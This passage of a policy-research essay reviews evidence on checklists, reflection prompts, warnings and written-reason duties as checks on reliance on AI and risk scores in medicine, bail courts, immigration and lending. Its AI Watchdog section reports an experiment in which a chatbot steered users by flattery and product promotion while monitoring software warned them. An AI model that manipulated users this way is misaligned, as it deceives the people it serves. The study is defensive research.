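O'Sullivan and Schofield tested a set of prompts called SLOW. The letters stand for asking whether one is *sure*, *looking* for what is missing and how the findings link up, and considering the *opposite* and the *worst* case. Volunteers from medical students to senior doctors solved ten written cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half the volunteers had to complete an on-screen checklist of the prompts after each case.

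The prompts did not help. Participants who used them solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for one more correct answer in every ten cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more, so a gain of that size is unlikely. But the researchers had planned for 168 participants and could use the answers of only 76, because about three quarters of those who started gave up or gave unusable answers.

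People who used SLOW did not take significantly longer either (about 25 minutes, compared with 23). O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some simply clicked through the checklist. If so, the trial shows the effect of ticking boxes, and is weaker evidence of how the questions might affect someone who thinks about them.

The 20 students and doctors who discussed the cases aloud liked the prompts, although the trial found no gain in accuracy. They seldom changed an answer, but did so slightly more often when the prompts made them reconsider the data. Some kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan for the patient. A hospital that tests a time-out should therefore assess the tests and follow-up that doctors order as well as their diagnoses.

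Two other checklists also failed to improve accuracy. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* reports an experiment in which 31 paediatricians each read ten heart tracings. The 17 paediatricians who used a checklist were not significantly better than the rest at finding abnormalities linked to sudden cardiac death, although such a small study could have missed a modest benefit.

*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* had 14 participants read X-rays with AI and give their diagnoses before and after using a checklist. None became more accurate, and three became less accurate, including one whose score fell from 80% to 40%. Six became more confident although their accuracy had not changed. These results are a reason to test a checklist before making it compulsory, although a study with so few readers and no comparison group cannot show that checklists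 do harm.

Telling doctors to slow down has no better record. In one experiment that Hartigan and colleagues describe, residents (doctors in specialist training) given this advice spent more time on each case but were no more accurate. Training doctors to recognise their own biases has had mixed results. Mental health professionals who had this training made fewer errors in written cases about bipolar disorder in children, but medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies did not improve.

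### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection requires doctors to name other diagnoses, compare them, and look for findings that contradict the one they favour, which demands more than a general reminder about bias. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, describes a study in which 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a referral diagnosis.

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
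|---|---|---|
| Referral diagnosis misleading: resident confirmed it | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Referral diagnosis correct: resident was right | 49.1% | 62.0% |

A referral diagnosis resembles an AI's suggestion because the doctor reads someone else's answer before forming an opinion. Reflection helped whether the referral diagnosis was right or wrong, so it did not simply make residents more suspicious. We don't yet know whether the benefit would carry over to a real AI system, which may present its suggestion with more confidence and be right far more often than a referral.

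Whether deliberation helps seems to depend heavily on how much the person knows. Hartigan and colleagues describe experiments by Mamede in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. A student who lists three alternatives may choose between them for bad reasons. Hartigan and colleagues are unsure whether residents benefited from the reflection or from the extra time. Time alone is probably not the explanation, since advice to slow down has achieved little.

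Less evidence supports simply asking people to consider an alternative. In psychology experiments, thinking of any other outcome has reduced overconfidence about as well as thinking of the opposite one. In medicine, Hartigan and colleagues found that students who used a structured format to present cases offered a wider range of diagnoses and justified them more fully, but the study did not establish that their diagnoses were correct more often.

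Most of this research used written or simulated cases, a limitation that *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes for studies of clinicians' thinking in general. Hartigan and colleagues mention one result with real patients. Hospital doctors who used a guided form to reflect on why patients had been readmitted changed how they planned discharges, and 30-day readmissions fell and stayed lower. These doctors had time to think because they were reviewing past cases, so the study does not show that the form would work while a patient is waiting.

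### Questions about an AI's plan

People increasingly have to review the plan an AI writes before it carries out a task, and Ghosh and colleagues tested reasoning prompts for this kind of review. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Participants saw the AI's plan and draft and rated how ready these were to use. Some then had to answer questions about the plan before giving a final rating and written feedback. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

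One group was prompted to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could choose from a list or write their own answer. A second group was prompted to say which step was most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the "what if" questions, but neither prompt, alone or combined with the other, differed significantly from the button. The result therefore favors the assumptions prompt over the "what if" questions without showing that either is better than no prompt. Also, 60 people finished in the button group but only 45 in the assumptions group. If the assumptions prompt drove away impatient people, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

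A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, people who identified assumptions had less than half the button group's odds of answering accurately. It also shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, although the raw figures show they did worse. The model's outcome may have been coded backwards, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the discrepancy, the result is not a sound basis for a rule.

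People who answered both prompts rated them as more helpful than did people who answered only one, but they did not judge the work significantly better. They also found the prompts more mentally demanding than did people who only identified assumptions.

### Warnings as a cheaper alternative

The AI Watchdog experiment compared a warning that participants could dismiss with one that required a typed reply before they could continue. Separate software monitored a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer people by flattering them or praising one product over another. When the software detected this, a cartoon dog barked, and the screen named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the conversation. Some participants saw the version they could dismiss, and others saw the one they had to answer.

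The dismissable warning reduced how often people followed the steered suggestions, from 72% to 54%, while the compulsory reply had no clear benefit. One of the chatbot's suggestions was a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby. Half of the people without a warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning.

Requiring a reply may have failed because the software interrupted so often. It missed about one of the ten planned attempts at steering and raised nearly four false alarms, so a typical participant had to write around 13 replies in 28 turns of conversation. The software accepted any reply, however short. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a single well-timed question whose answer somebody will read.

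The benefit of the plain warning also calls for some caution, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues had chosen a different main outcome. They measured how often people flagged manipulative messages, and no version of the tool improved this. Four fifths of participants never flagged one. People with the plain warning made better choices but did not report noticing more manipulation, so an employer who judges a warning by asking staff what they noticed could discard one that works.

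People briefed in advance about the chatbot's tactics followed fewer of its suggestions, about 60%, but the difference could be due to chance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides more evidence on warnings that people read once at the start. Its three experiments reused the tissue-sample task from Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, in which the AI was always wrong about one type of sample. The table gives people's error rates on that type.

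| Experiment | What people read at the start | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
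| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, only people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time did significantly better than those who read nothing about accuracy, and only in the later part of their work with the AI. Performance did not differ significantly between the two ways of stating the same accuracy. Still, an organisation can put the error rate in its instructions at no cost, and people who saw it did no worse on samples where the AI was right.

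The general warning is less dependable. It clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same wording barely helped in the third while people were using the AI. The evidence that it protected them afterwards is suggestive at best. Vicente and Matute conclude that it did, because the warned group's error rate was no longer significantly higher than that of people who had never had AI, but it was also not significantly lower than that of people who had used the AI without a warning. People who had no AI made far fewer errors than either group that did.

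These experiments suggest that a warning should be specific and appear when it is needed. The barking dog warning identified a problem in the message on the screen, while Vicente and Matute gave people a general caution before showing them 60 images. The tasks were also very different, so timing may not be the only reason for the results. A specific warning also needs a source of information other than the AI it warns about. Software can warn a doctor that a recommended drug conflicts with an allergy in the patient's record, but it cannot usefully warn about an error that the record doesn't reveal.

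### Matching the prompt to the person

Hospitals have good reason to require checks of facts that a colleague can confirm on the spot, as long as they also train the team. For checking reasoning, deliberate reflection has the best support, and it is most likely to help qualified staff with a complicated case. The form used for this reflection should ask them for evidence for and against at least two answers, including the AI's. Trainees may do better to go through the questions with someone more senior. Hartigan and colleagues mention a study in which emergency doctors who systematically cross-checked each other's cases had fewer adverse events, though the cross-checks may not have been the cause.

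A specific warning suits members of the public and staff who make many quick decisions better than a form does. There is too little evidence for acronyms about bias and instructions to slow down to justify making them compulsory for anyone.

None of these experiments tested loan officers or judges. A credit score resembles a referral diagnosis, so a lender could try asking loan officers which documents support the score and which contradict it. People may also answer such questions better when their answers have consequences. Participants in the Watchdog experiment could type a single letter and continue, but a judge's written reasons go to the losing side, which may use them to appeal.

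## Requiring written reasons from judges and officials

Courts and public offices ask for written reasons partly so that someone who has lost a case can learn why, and so that an appeal court can see whether the judge applied the right rule to the right facts. The duty is also supposed to improve the decision, because a judge who has to write out an argument may notice its flaws. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, write that both the act of writing and the added accountability are expected to lead to more deliberate thinking. They also note that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any.

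Readers can tell whether written reasons inform the losing side and give an appeal court something to examine, but testing whether writing them improved the decision requires an experiment. There is encouraging but limited evidence that it helps when judges write the reasons themselves before they decide. When people work with an algorithm, however, they are sometimes required to give reasons only if they disagree with it, which makes agreeing easier.

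### Writing before deciding

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the duty to write reasons on working Chinese judges. In a session in September 2016, 145 judges from Zhejiang Province read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter, and set a sentence. Some of them also read that she was a corrupt official and that the stolen money was a bribe. Another court was going to try the bribery, so it should not have affected their decisions in this case.

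Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could enter a decision.

| Average sentence, in years | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons removed about three quarters of the effect of the irrelevant fact. The statistical support is modest, since each group in this session had only about 25 judges or fewer and the improvement was significant only at the 10% level. Waiting a minute did about as well on sentences, with weaker statistical support, but hardly changed the gap in conviction rates. Some of the benefit of writing may therefore come from the time it takes. Judges who wrote first spent 322 seconds on the case, compared with 206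 for those who decided at once, and they were less confident in the result.

A second case tested whether writing made judges less responsive to any unfavorable fact about a defendant. The added fact was a recent theft conviction, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Judges added about a year for it whether or not they had written reasons first, so writing seems to have weakened only the improper influence.

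Liu also found that delegating the writing, as judges do when a clerk drafts the opinion, reinforced bias. Courts that let an AI draft the reasons may run the same risk.

None of these judges had advice from an algorithm. Unlike a bribe in another case, which is clearly irrelevant, a risk score is usually relevant and may be right, so a judge can cite it in the written reasons. An experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues in 2000 is a little closer to deciding with a risk score. Car experts valuing a car were less swayed by a suggested price when the researchers had them think of arguments against it. This suggests that a form should have judges write what counts against the score as well as why their decision is right.

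Written reasons are also a poor guide to what influenced the judge's decision. In further experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019) found in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision influenced by an improper factor. A judge can therefore decide first, look for supporting law afterwards, and still write a well-argued opinion.

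### Who will read the reasons, and what they will ask

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research, which goes back decades, on how people think when they expect to have to explain themselves. It finds that accountability helps only under particular conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how they decided than in what they decided. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to use the explanation to defend what they did.

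An official who must justify rejecting the department's software faces nearly the opposite conditions. The official has already decided, and knows that the managers who bought the software expect staff to follow it most of the time.

In the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who had to justify their process generally weighed evidence better than people who answered only for results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) later randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. But there, those who answered for their results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning did lead forecasters to share knowledge that helped others.

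Bail judges get feedback on only one kind of mistake. People can see when someone a judge released commits a crime, but they can't find out whether someone the judge detained would have behaved well if released. Holding judges accountable for results would therefore push them towards detention. This is a good argument for examining their reasoning in bail cases, even if results are a better standard elsewhere, such as in forecasting, where people eventually find out whether they were right.

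### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By early 2011, a court employee interviewed each arrested person, added up points for factors such as pending cases and missed court dates, and described the case to a judge by telephone within 24 hours. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. The employee could choose whether to mention the risk level, and the judge decided within minutes.

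In June 2011 a new law required the call to include the risk level and attached a default to it. *Pretrial release and bail options* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2011) requires the court to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money up front. For moderate-risk defendants, the court must also consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests. There is no default for high-risk defendants.

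The duty to give reasons was much weaker. That section requires a written order only when the court denies a defendant the $100 credit towards bail for each day in jail. Separately, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* requires documented reasons for refusing release on certain drug charges that are likely to end in probation. For an ordinary departure from the default, judges gave their reason by phone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a few words to the court employee, such as "flight risk", were enough. The Intercept (2020) found no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

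Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that pretrial release would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4 points. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson also found that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

Albright's results look more dramatic because they measure whether judges demanded money, not whether defendants got out of jail. Before the reform, judges set bail without money in 32% of cases. The new default applied to 90% of cases. In about 131,000 cases, the policy increased these lenient decisions by half for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of the increase could have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, though Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of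 cases. The recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

Judges changed their decisions a good deal but still rejected the default very often. The duty to give a reason was not much of an obstacle, because a judge could satisfy it by saying two words, such as "flight risk". It also left a poor record. The court data do not show what the judge and the employee discussed, and a defendant who wanted to challenge "flight risk" had no facts to dispute.

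### Why a recommendation changes decisions

The recommendation told judges nothing new about a defendant whose risk level they already knew. Albright tests the idea that it worked by reducing the blame for a mistake. In a simple version of the model, a judge demands money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance of detention under money bail × cost of detention to the judge

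Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would receive 10 points of blame. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a 3-point penalty. The expected blame is 2 points and the expected penalty from detention is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong. If that reduces the blame to 6 points, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the same defendant, even though the judge's view of the risk hasn't changed.

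The most obvious cases support this account. For people on minor charges with no risk factors, a "low risk" label adds almost nothing to what the judge can already see, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Officials can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal partly because a person who went on to kill had been given low bail that did not match the risk assessment. Officials may therefore find it harder to reject a recommendation to detain than a recommendation to release. Immigration officials also seem to respond to recommendations. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its tool, the agency's release rate fell by half, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

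Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on errors people made when calculating the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences that judges imposed. Requiring judges to explain departures from the recommendation would not have caught these errors, because the misled judges were the ones who did not depart.

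The Kentucky reform also opened a racial gap in lenient bail. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received it at similar rates, but the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose between judges, because those in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. The same scores and default still produced unequal results because judges were free to depart from the recommendation and some did so more than others. Reading one judge's reasons would not reveal this pattern, so a court would have to compare departures across judges and counties.

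### Randomised trials in Dane County and Utah

Kentucky introduced its default everywhere at once, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA rates the risk that a person will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for violence, and a local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit.

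According to the first paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and this in effect randomised which cases came to the judge with a PSA. Judges always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area. They could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

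Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The software made a recommendation in every case, so they could compare the judge's decision with the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it.

| Share of cases | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
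| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not improve their error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then missed court or offended, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but because chance determined which judges saw the score, the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups.

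When the researchers treated the PSA's recommendation as the decision, its error rate for missed court dates and violent crime was significantly higher than that of judges, whether or not the judges saw the score. This was mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, although that test dates from 2024 and newer models might do better.

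In Utah, judges disagreed with the same score far more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,855 people, counting only each person's first arrest. Judges made the first decision online from the file, without a hearing. When they did not see the PSA, they demanded cash in 52.7% of all cases even though the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw it, this fell to 46.1%. Those shares correspond to about 80% and 72% of the people for whom the PSA favoured release. When judge and score disagreed, the judge was usually the harsher, the opposite of the pattern in Dane County.

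These trials indicate roughly how far a recommendation shifts judges who are free to ignore it, which is a useful baseline for any court that wants to test a duty to give written reasons. They did not vary whether judges had to write reasons, so they cannot show what that duty would add.

### When only disagreement needs an explanation

When officials must give reasons only for overriding a recommendation, rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office's tool for Identifying and Prioritising Immigration Cases reportedly worked this way. The Guardian described its training manuals in November 2024, after the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while those who accepted it clicked a button and confirmed that other systems were up to date,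 with no explanation required. The Home Office said that a person remained accountable for each decision. This description comes from press accounts of the manuals, not a published rule, and the department may have changed the procedure since.

Suppose an official handles 60 cases a day and would reject ten recommendations after a fair look at the files. If accepting takes a few seconds and rejecting takes four minutes of writing, those ten rejections add about 40 minutes to the day. An official who is behind on a target can save that time by accepting the recommendations in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

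The rule also distorts the record. An auditor can read why officials rejected the software's output but not why they accepted it, and the accepted cases include every case of overreliance. If the software flags a person's file by mistake and the official clicks "accept", that person has no written reasons from the official to challenge.

Requiring a reason only for departing from the default does not always lead people to follow it. Kentucky judges worked under such a rule and still departed from the default very often. Giving a reason by phone took seconds, and many judges probably minded that less than the risk of being blamed for a bad release. An official deciding immigration cases faces a longer form and may have little to gain from disagreeing. Anyone writing such a rule should therefore consider everything that makes one answer easier than the other, including workload, managers' expectations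 and fear of bad publicity, as well as the form.

### The case for making overrides harder

Requiring reasons only for overrides is defensible because overriding a tested score can let in favouritism, prejudice and whim, as the racial gap in Kentucky suggests. If most overrides make decisions worse, a rule that discourages them helps even if it doesn't make anyone think more carefully. It also saves time for everyone who agrees with the score.

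Some evidence supports this. In a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial score, researchers compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

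The Dane County results suggest the opposite. The score had a higher error rate than the judges, at least on missed court dates and violent crime. When there are only two options and one is right, exactly one of the two is wrong whenever judge and score disagree, so the judges must have been right in more than half of those disagreements. Pushing them towards the score would have added errors.

Suppose judges would override a score in 100 cases and be right in 40 of them. If a duty to write reasons deters half of the right overrides and half of the wrong ones, it prevents 30 errors and loses 20 corrections. If the judges would have been right in 60 cases, the same duty prevents 20 errors and loses 30 corrections. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, discouraging overrides at random helps only if fewer than half of them are right. Each court has to find out how often its own judges'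 overrides are right, because a score that is more accurate than the judges in one city may be less accurate than those in another.

A better duty to give reasons would discourage bad overrides more than good ones. That is plausible if the judge has to name a fact, which is easy unless the judge has only a hunch. It is much less plausible if a stock phrase such as "flight risk" is enough.

Judges also sometimes override a score for reasons other than accuracy. In later work on felony sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants even though the score rated them as likely to reoffend. Measured by reoffending, these decisions were mistakes. A judge might answer that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, which is a question of justice that a prediction cannot settle. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025),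 a study of how judges' concern for legitimacy affects their use of scores, adds that a score can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the standing of those who rely on it. Written reasons let an appeal court or the public see whether the judge disputed the prediction or thought something else mattered more.

### Better ways to ask for reasons

The simplest fix is to ask the same question, with the same space for an answer, whichever way the person decides, so that agreeing no longer saves work. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA disagreed with it in 24.5% of cases, so requiring notes in every case would have meant about four times as many as requiring them only for overrides. Few courts have time for that, and judges who write hundreds of notes will start to repeat themselves. A court could instead require judges to write two specific sentences in every case with serious consequences,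 and ask for reasons in a random sample of the rest, selected before the judge decides.

It also matters when judges write their reasons. Liu's judges wrote theirs before deciding, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that requiring reasons works best before people have committed themselves. A court that uses a risk score could ask the judge for a provisional decision and reasons before showing the score. Utah's judges already worked online from written files, so the software could have kept the PSA closed until the judge had saved a first entry. Kentucky could have done the same by phone, with the employee describing the arrest first and giving the risk level last. This may not make the final decisions much more accurate, but it would give the court a record of what the judge thought before seeing the score.

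The content of the reasons probably deserves the most care. A later bill in the Kentucky Legislature would have required courts to make "a written finding citing reasons specific to the defendant", by clear and convincing evidence, before treating someone as a flight risk or a danger. The Kentucky Revised Statutes as of January 2025 do not contain that wording. They require courts to consider the risk assessment but keep the old, narrow duty to give written reasons.

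Even a specific fact may add nothing if the score already includes it. Missed court dates are an input to most pretrial scores, so a judge who cites them to justify a harsher decision counts them twice. These invented entries show the difference.

| Judge's entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Flight risk" | Nothing; it repeats the legal test and would fit any file |
| "I agree with the score" | Nothing; it mentions no fact about the person |
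| "Missed court twice last year" | Check it, but the score already includes it |
| "Missed court twice last year while in hospital; discharge papers on file" | Check it, and see why the score may be too high |
| "Low score, but the officer's statement records a threat to a witness" | Check it, and see why the score may be too low |

A form can ask, "Which fact in this file, not already in the score, supports your decision?" A judge who agrees with the score can answer too, for example by noting that the defendant's employer has confirmed a steady job. The form should accept "None" as an answer, because sometimes the score already reflects every relevant fact and a forced answer would be padding.

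The form should also ask what the intervention would achieve. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, not whether cash bail would help. Bail would make no difference to some people, who would offend or stay out of trouble regardless. It would prevent others from committing a crime, and it might lead a few to commit one, perhaps because they lose their job while in jail. Public safety is a good reason to demand money only from people whose crimes bail would prevent, and a high score does not identify them. A judge who has to complete the sentence "cash bail will reduce the risk in this case because" may struggle to give a reason.

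A court could test such a form with the method used in Dane County. It could use case numbers to determine which judges have to complete the form, then compare error rates, time per case and the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. If the form only slows decisions, the court can drop it and still keep written reasons where defendants need them for an appeal.

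## Documenting judgment in lending and other financial decisions

A bank that uses credit scores can ask its staff for written reasons at several points in a loan decision, but US credit law focuses on refusals. When an officer overrides the score in the applicant's favour, usually only the bank's own policy applies. In field experiments, lenders have improved on a machine's recommendations, mainly when they had information about the borrower that the machine lacked. Those experiments did not test whether lenders judge better when they have to write down what they know.

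### One application from start to finish

In an invented example, a café owner asks a bank for $40,000 to add a second kitchen. The bank's policy requires two years of trading, but the café has been open for 20 months. The bank normally lends to applicants who score 620 or more, and the owner scores 610.

| Point in the process | What the officer decides | What the officer should record |
|---|---|---|
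| Policy exception | Whether to lend although the café is four months too young | What the rule is for, and what serves that purpose here |
| Low-side override | Whether to approve a score below the cut-off | A fact that the score does not include, such as a signed catering contract |
| High-side override | Whether to refuse, had the owner scored 650 | A fact that the score does not include, such as a lease about to end |
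| Refusal | Which factors actually led to the refusal | The principal reasons, for the notice to the applicant |

The two-year rule probably exists because many new businesses fail early. An officer can address that risk by writing that the owner ran another café for nine years, but not by writing "strong applicant". The officer might then be tempted to use the same nine years to excuse the low score. A bank can prevent this by asking for a separate fact for each departure and sending any application that needs two departures to someone more senior.

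If the owner had scored 650 and met every policy rule, the officer could have approved the loan without writing anything. Most of a lender's decisions are probably like this, so the usual paperwork, like the Home Office's, doesn't cover cases where an officer accepts a wrong score.

### The reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application has taken "adverse action" and must give its principal reasons, at least if the applicant asks. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can choose how many to give, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help, and it does not have to explain how a factor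 counted against the applicant. The café owner might therefore read "time in business" without learning how many more months would have been enough.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons. If the real reason is not on the list, ticking the nearest one does not satisfy the law. In an example from the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

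This matters most for high-side overrides, in which an officer refuses an applicant whose score is high enough for approval. If an applicant scores 650 but the officer refuses them because their lease is about to end, the notice has to mention the lease. The score did not cause the refusal, so the applicant's weakest scoring factors cannot explain it, and the officer needs to record the real reason at the time. When the score alone leads to the refusal, software can pick the factors and fill in the notice, so the lender can meet the legal requirement for accuracy without anyone thinking about the applicant.

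With a complex model, accurately identifying the factor that hurt an application most takes some judgment. For the café owner, it may be the café's age if an analyst compares her with the average applicant, but a low bank balance if the analyst compares her with someone who only just passed. Both answers describe the same model, so the lender should choose one method in advance, write down why, and use it for everyone.

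The CFPB once gave more guidance on this. In 2022, it warned lenders that they could not excuse themselves by calling their technology too complicated or opaque to understand (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular in 2023 called for more specific reasons for credit denials. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) objected that the circular's examples went far beyond the broad phrases on the Bureau's own form, such as "unable to verify income".

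The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. In 2026 a lender with an opaque model must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, but it has less federal guidance on how much detail to include.

A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the rule, in effect since 21 July, removes disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others. The firm adds that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the law. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National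 Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal court in Washington to intervene.

Two days after the rule took effect, the CFPB also removed disparate impact from the procedures its examiners follow, though Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the procedures still include a module on models. Treating similar applicants differently because of race or sex remains illegal. Overrides are an obvious place for this to happen, because an officer may find a reason to help one applicant but not look for a reason to help another. A lender will struggle to defend exceptions if it has no record of why officers made them.

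### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors also ask for critical thinking about the model itself. In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model's risks by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes.

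Those conditions resemble meaningful human review, but they apply to the model, not to any single loan. An analyst might notice that the model at the café owner's bank scores people badly whenever their income is seasonal. The analyst needs expertise to find the flaw, independence from the team that built the model, and enough influence to have it fixed. Meeting these conditions does not help a loan officer decide whether the café can repay $40,000.

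Officers' notes can still help the bank challenge the model. The guidance describes feedback from a model's users as valuable, and if 40 officers have written "income is seasonal" on their low-side overrides, someone should test whether the model handles seasonal income properly. This works only if the bank collects the notes in one place and assigns someone to read them.

The new guidance places fewer demands on banks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes it as more concise and less specific about how banks should manage model risk. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also defines a model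 more narrowly, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The café owner's score would count as a model, but the two-year trading rule probably would not.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve states this in a footnote, which adds that the principles do apply to other kinds of AI and that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loans but not a chatbot that reads the café's business plan and recommends a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and promises a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management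 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### Letting lenders adjust the machine's answer

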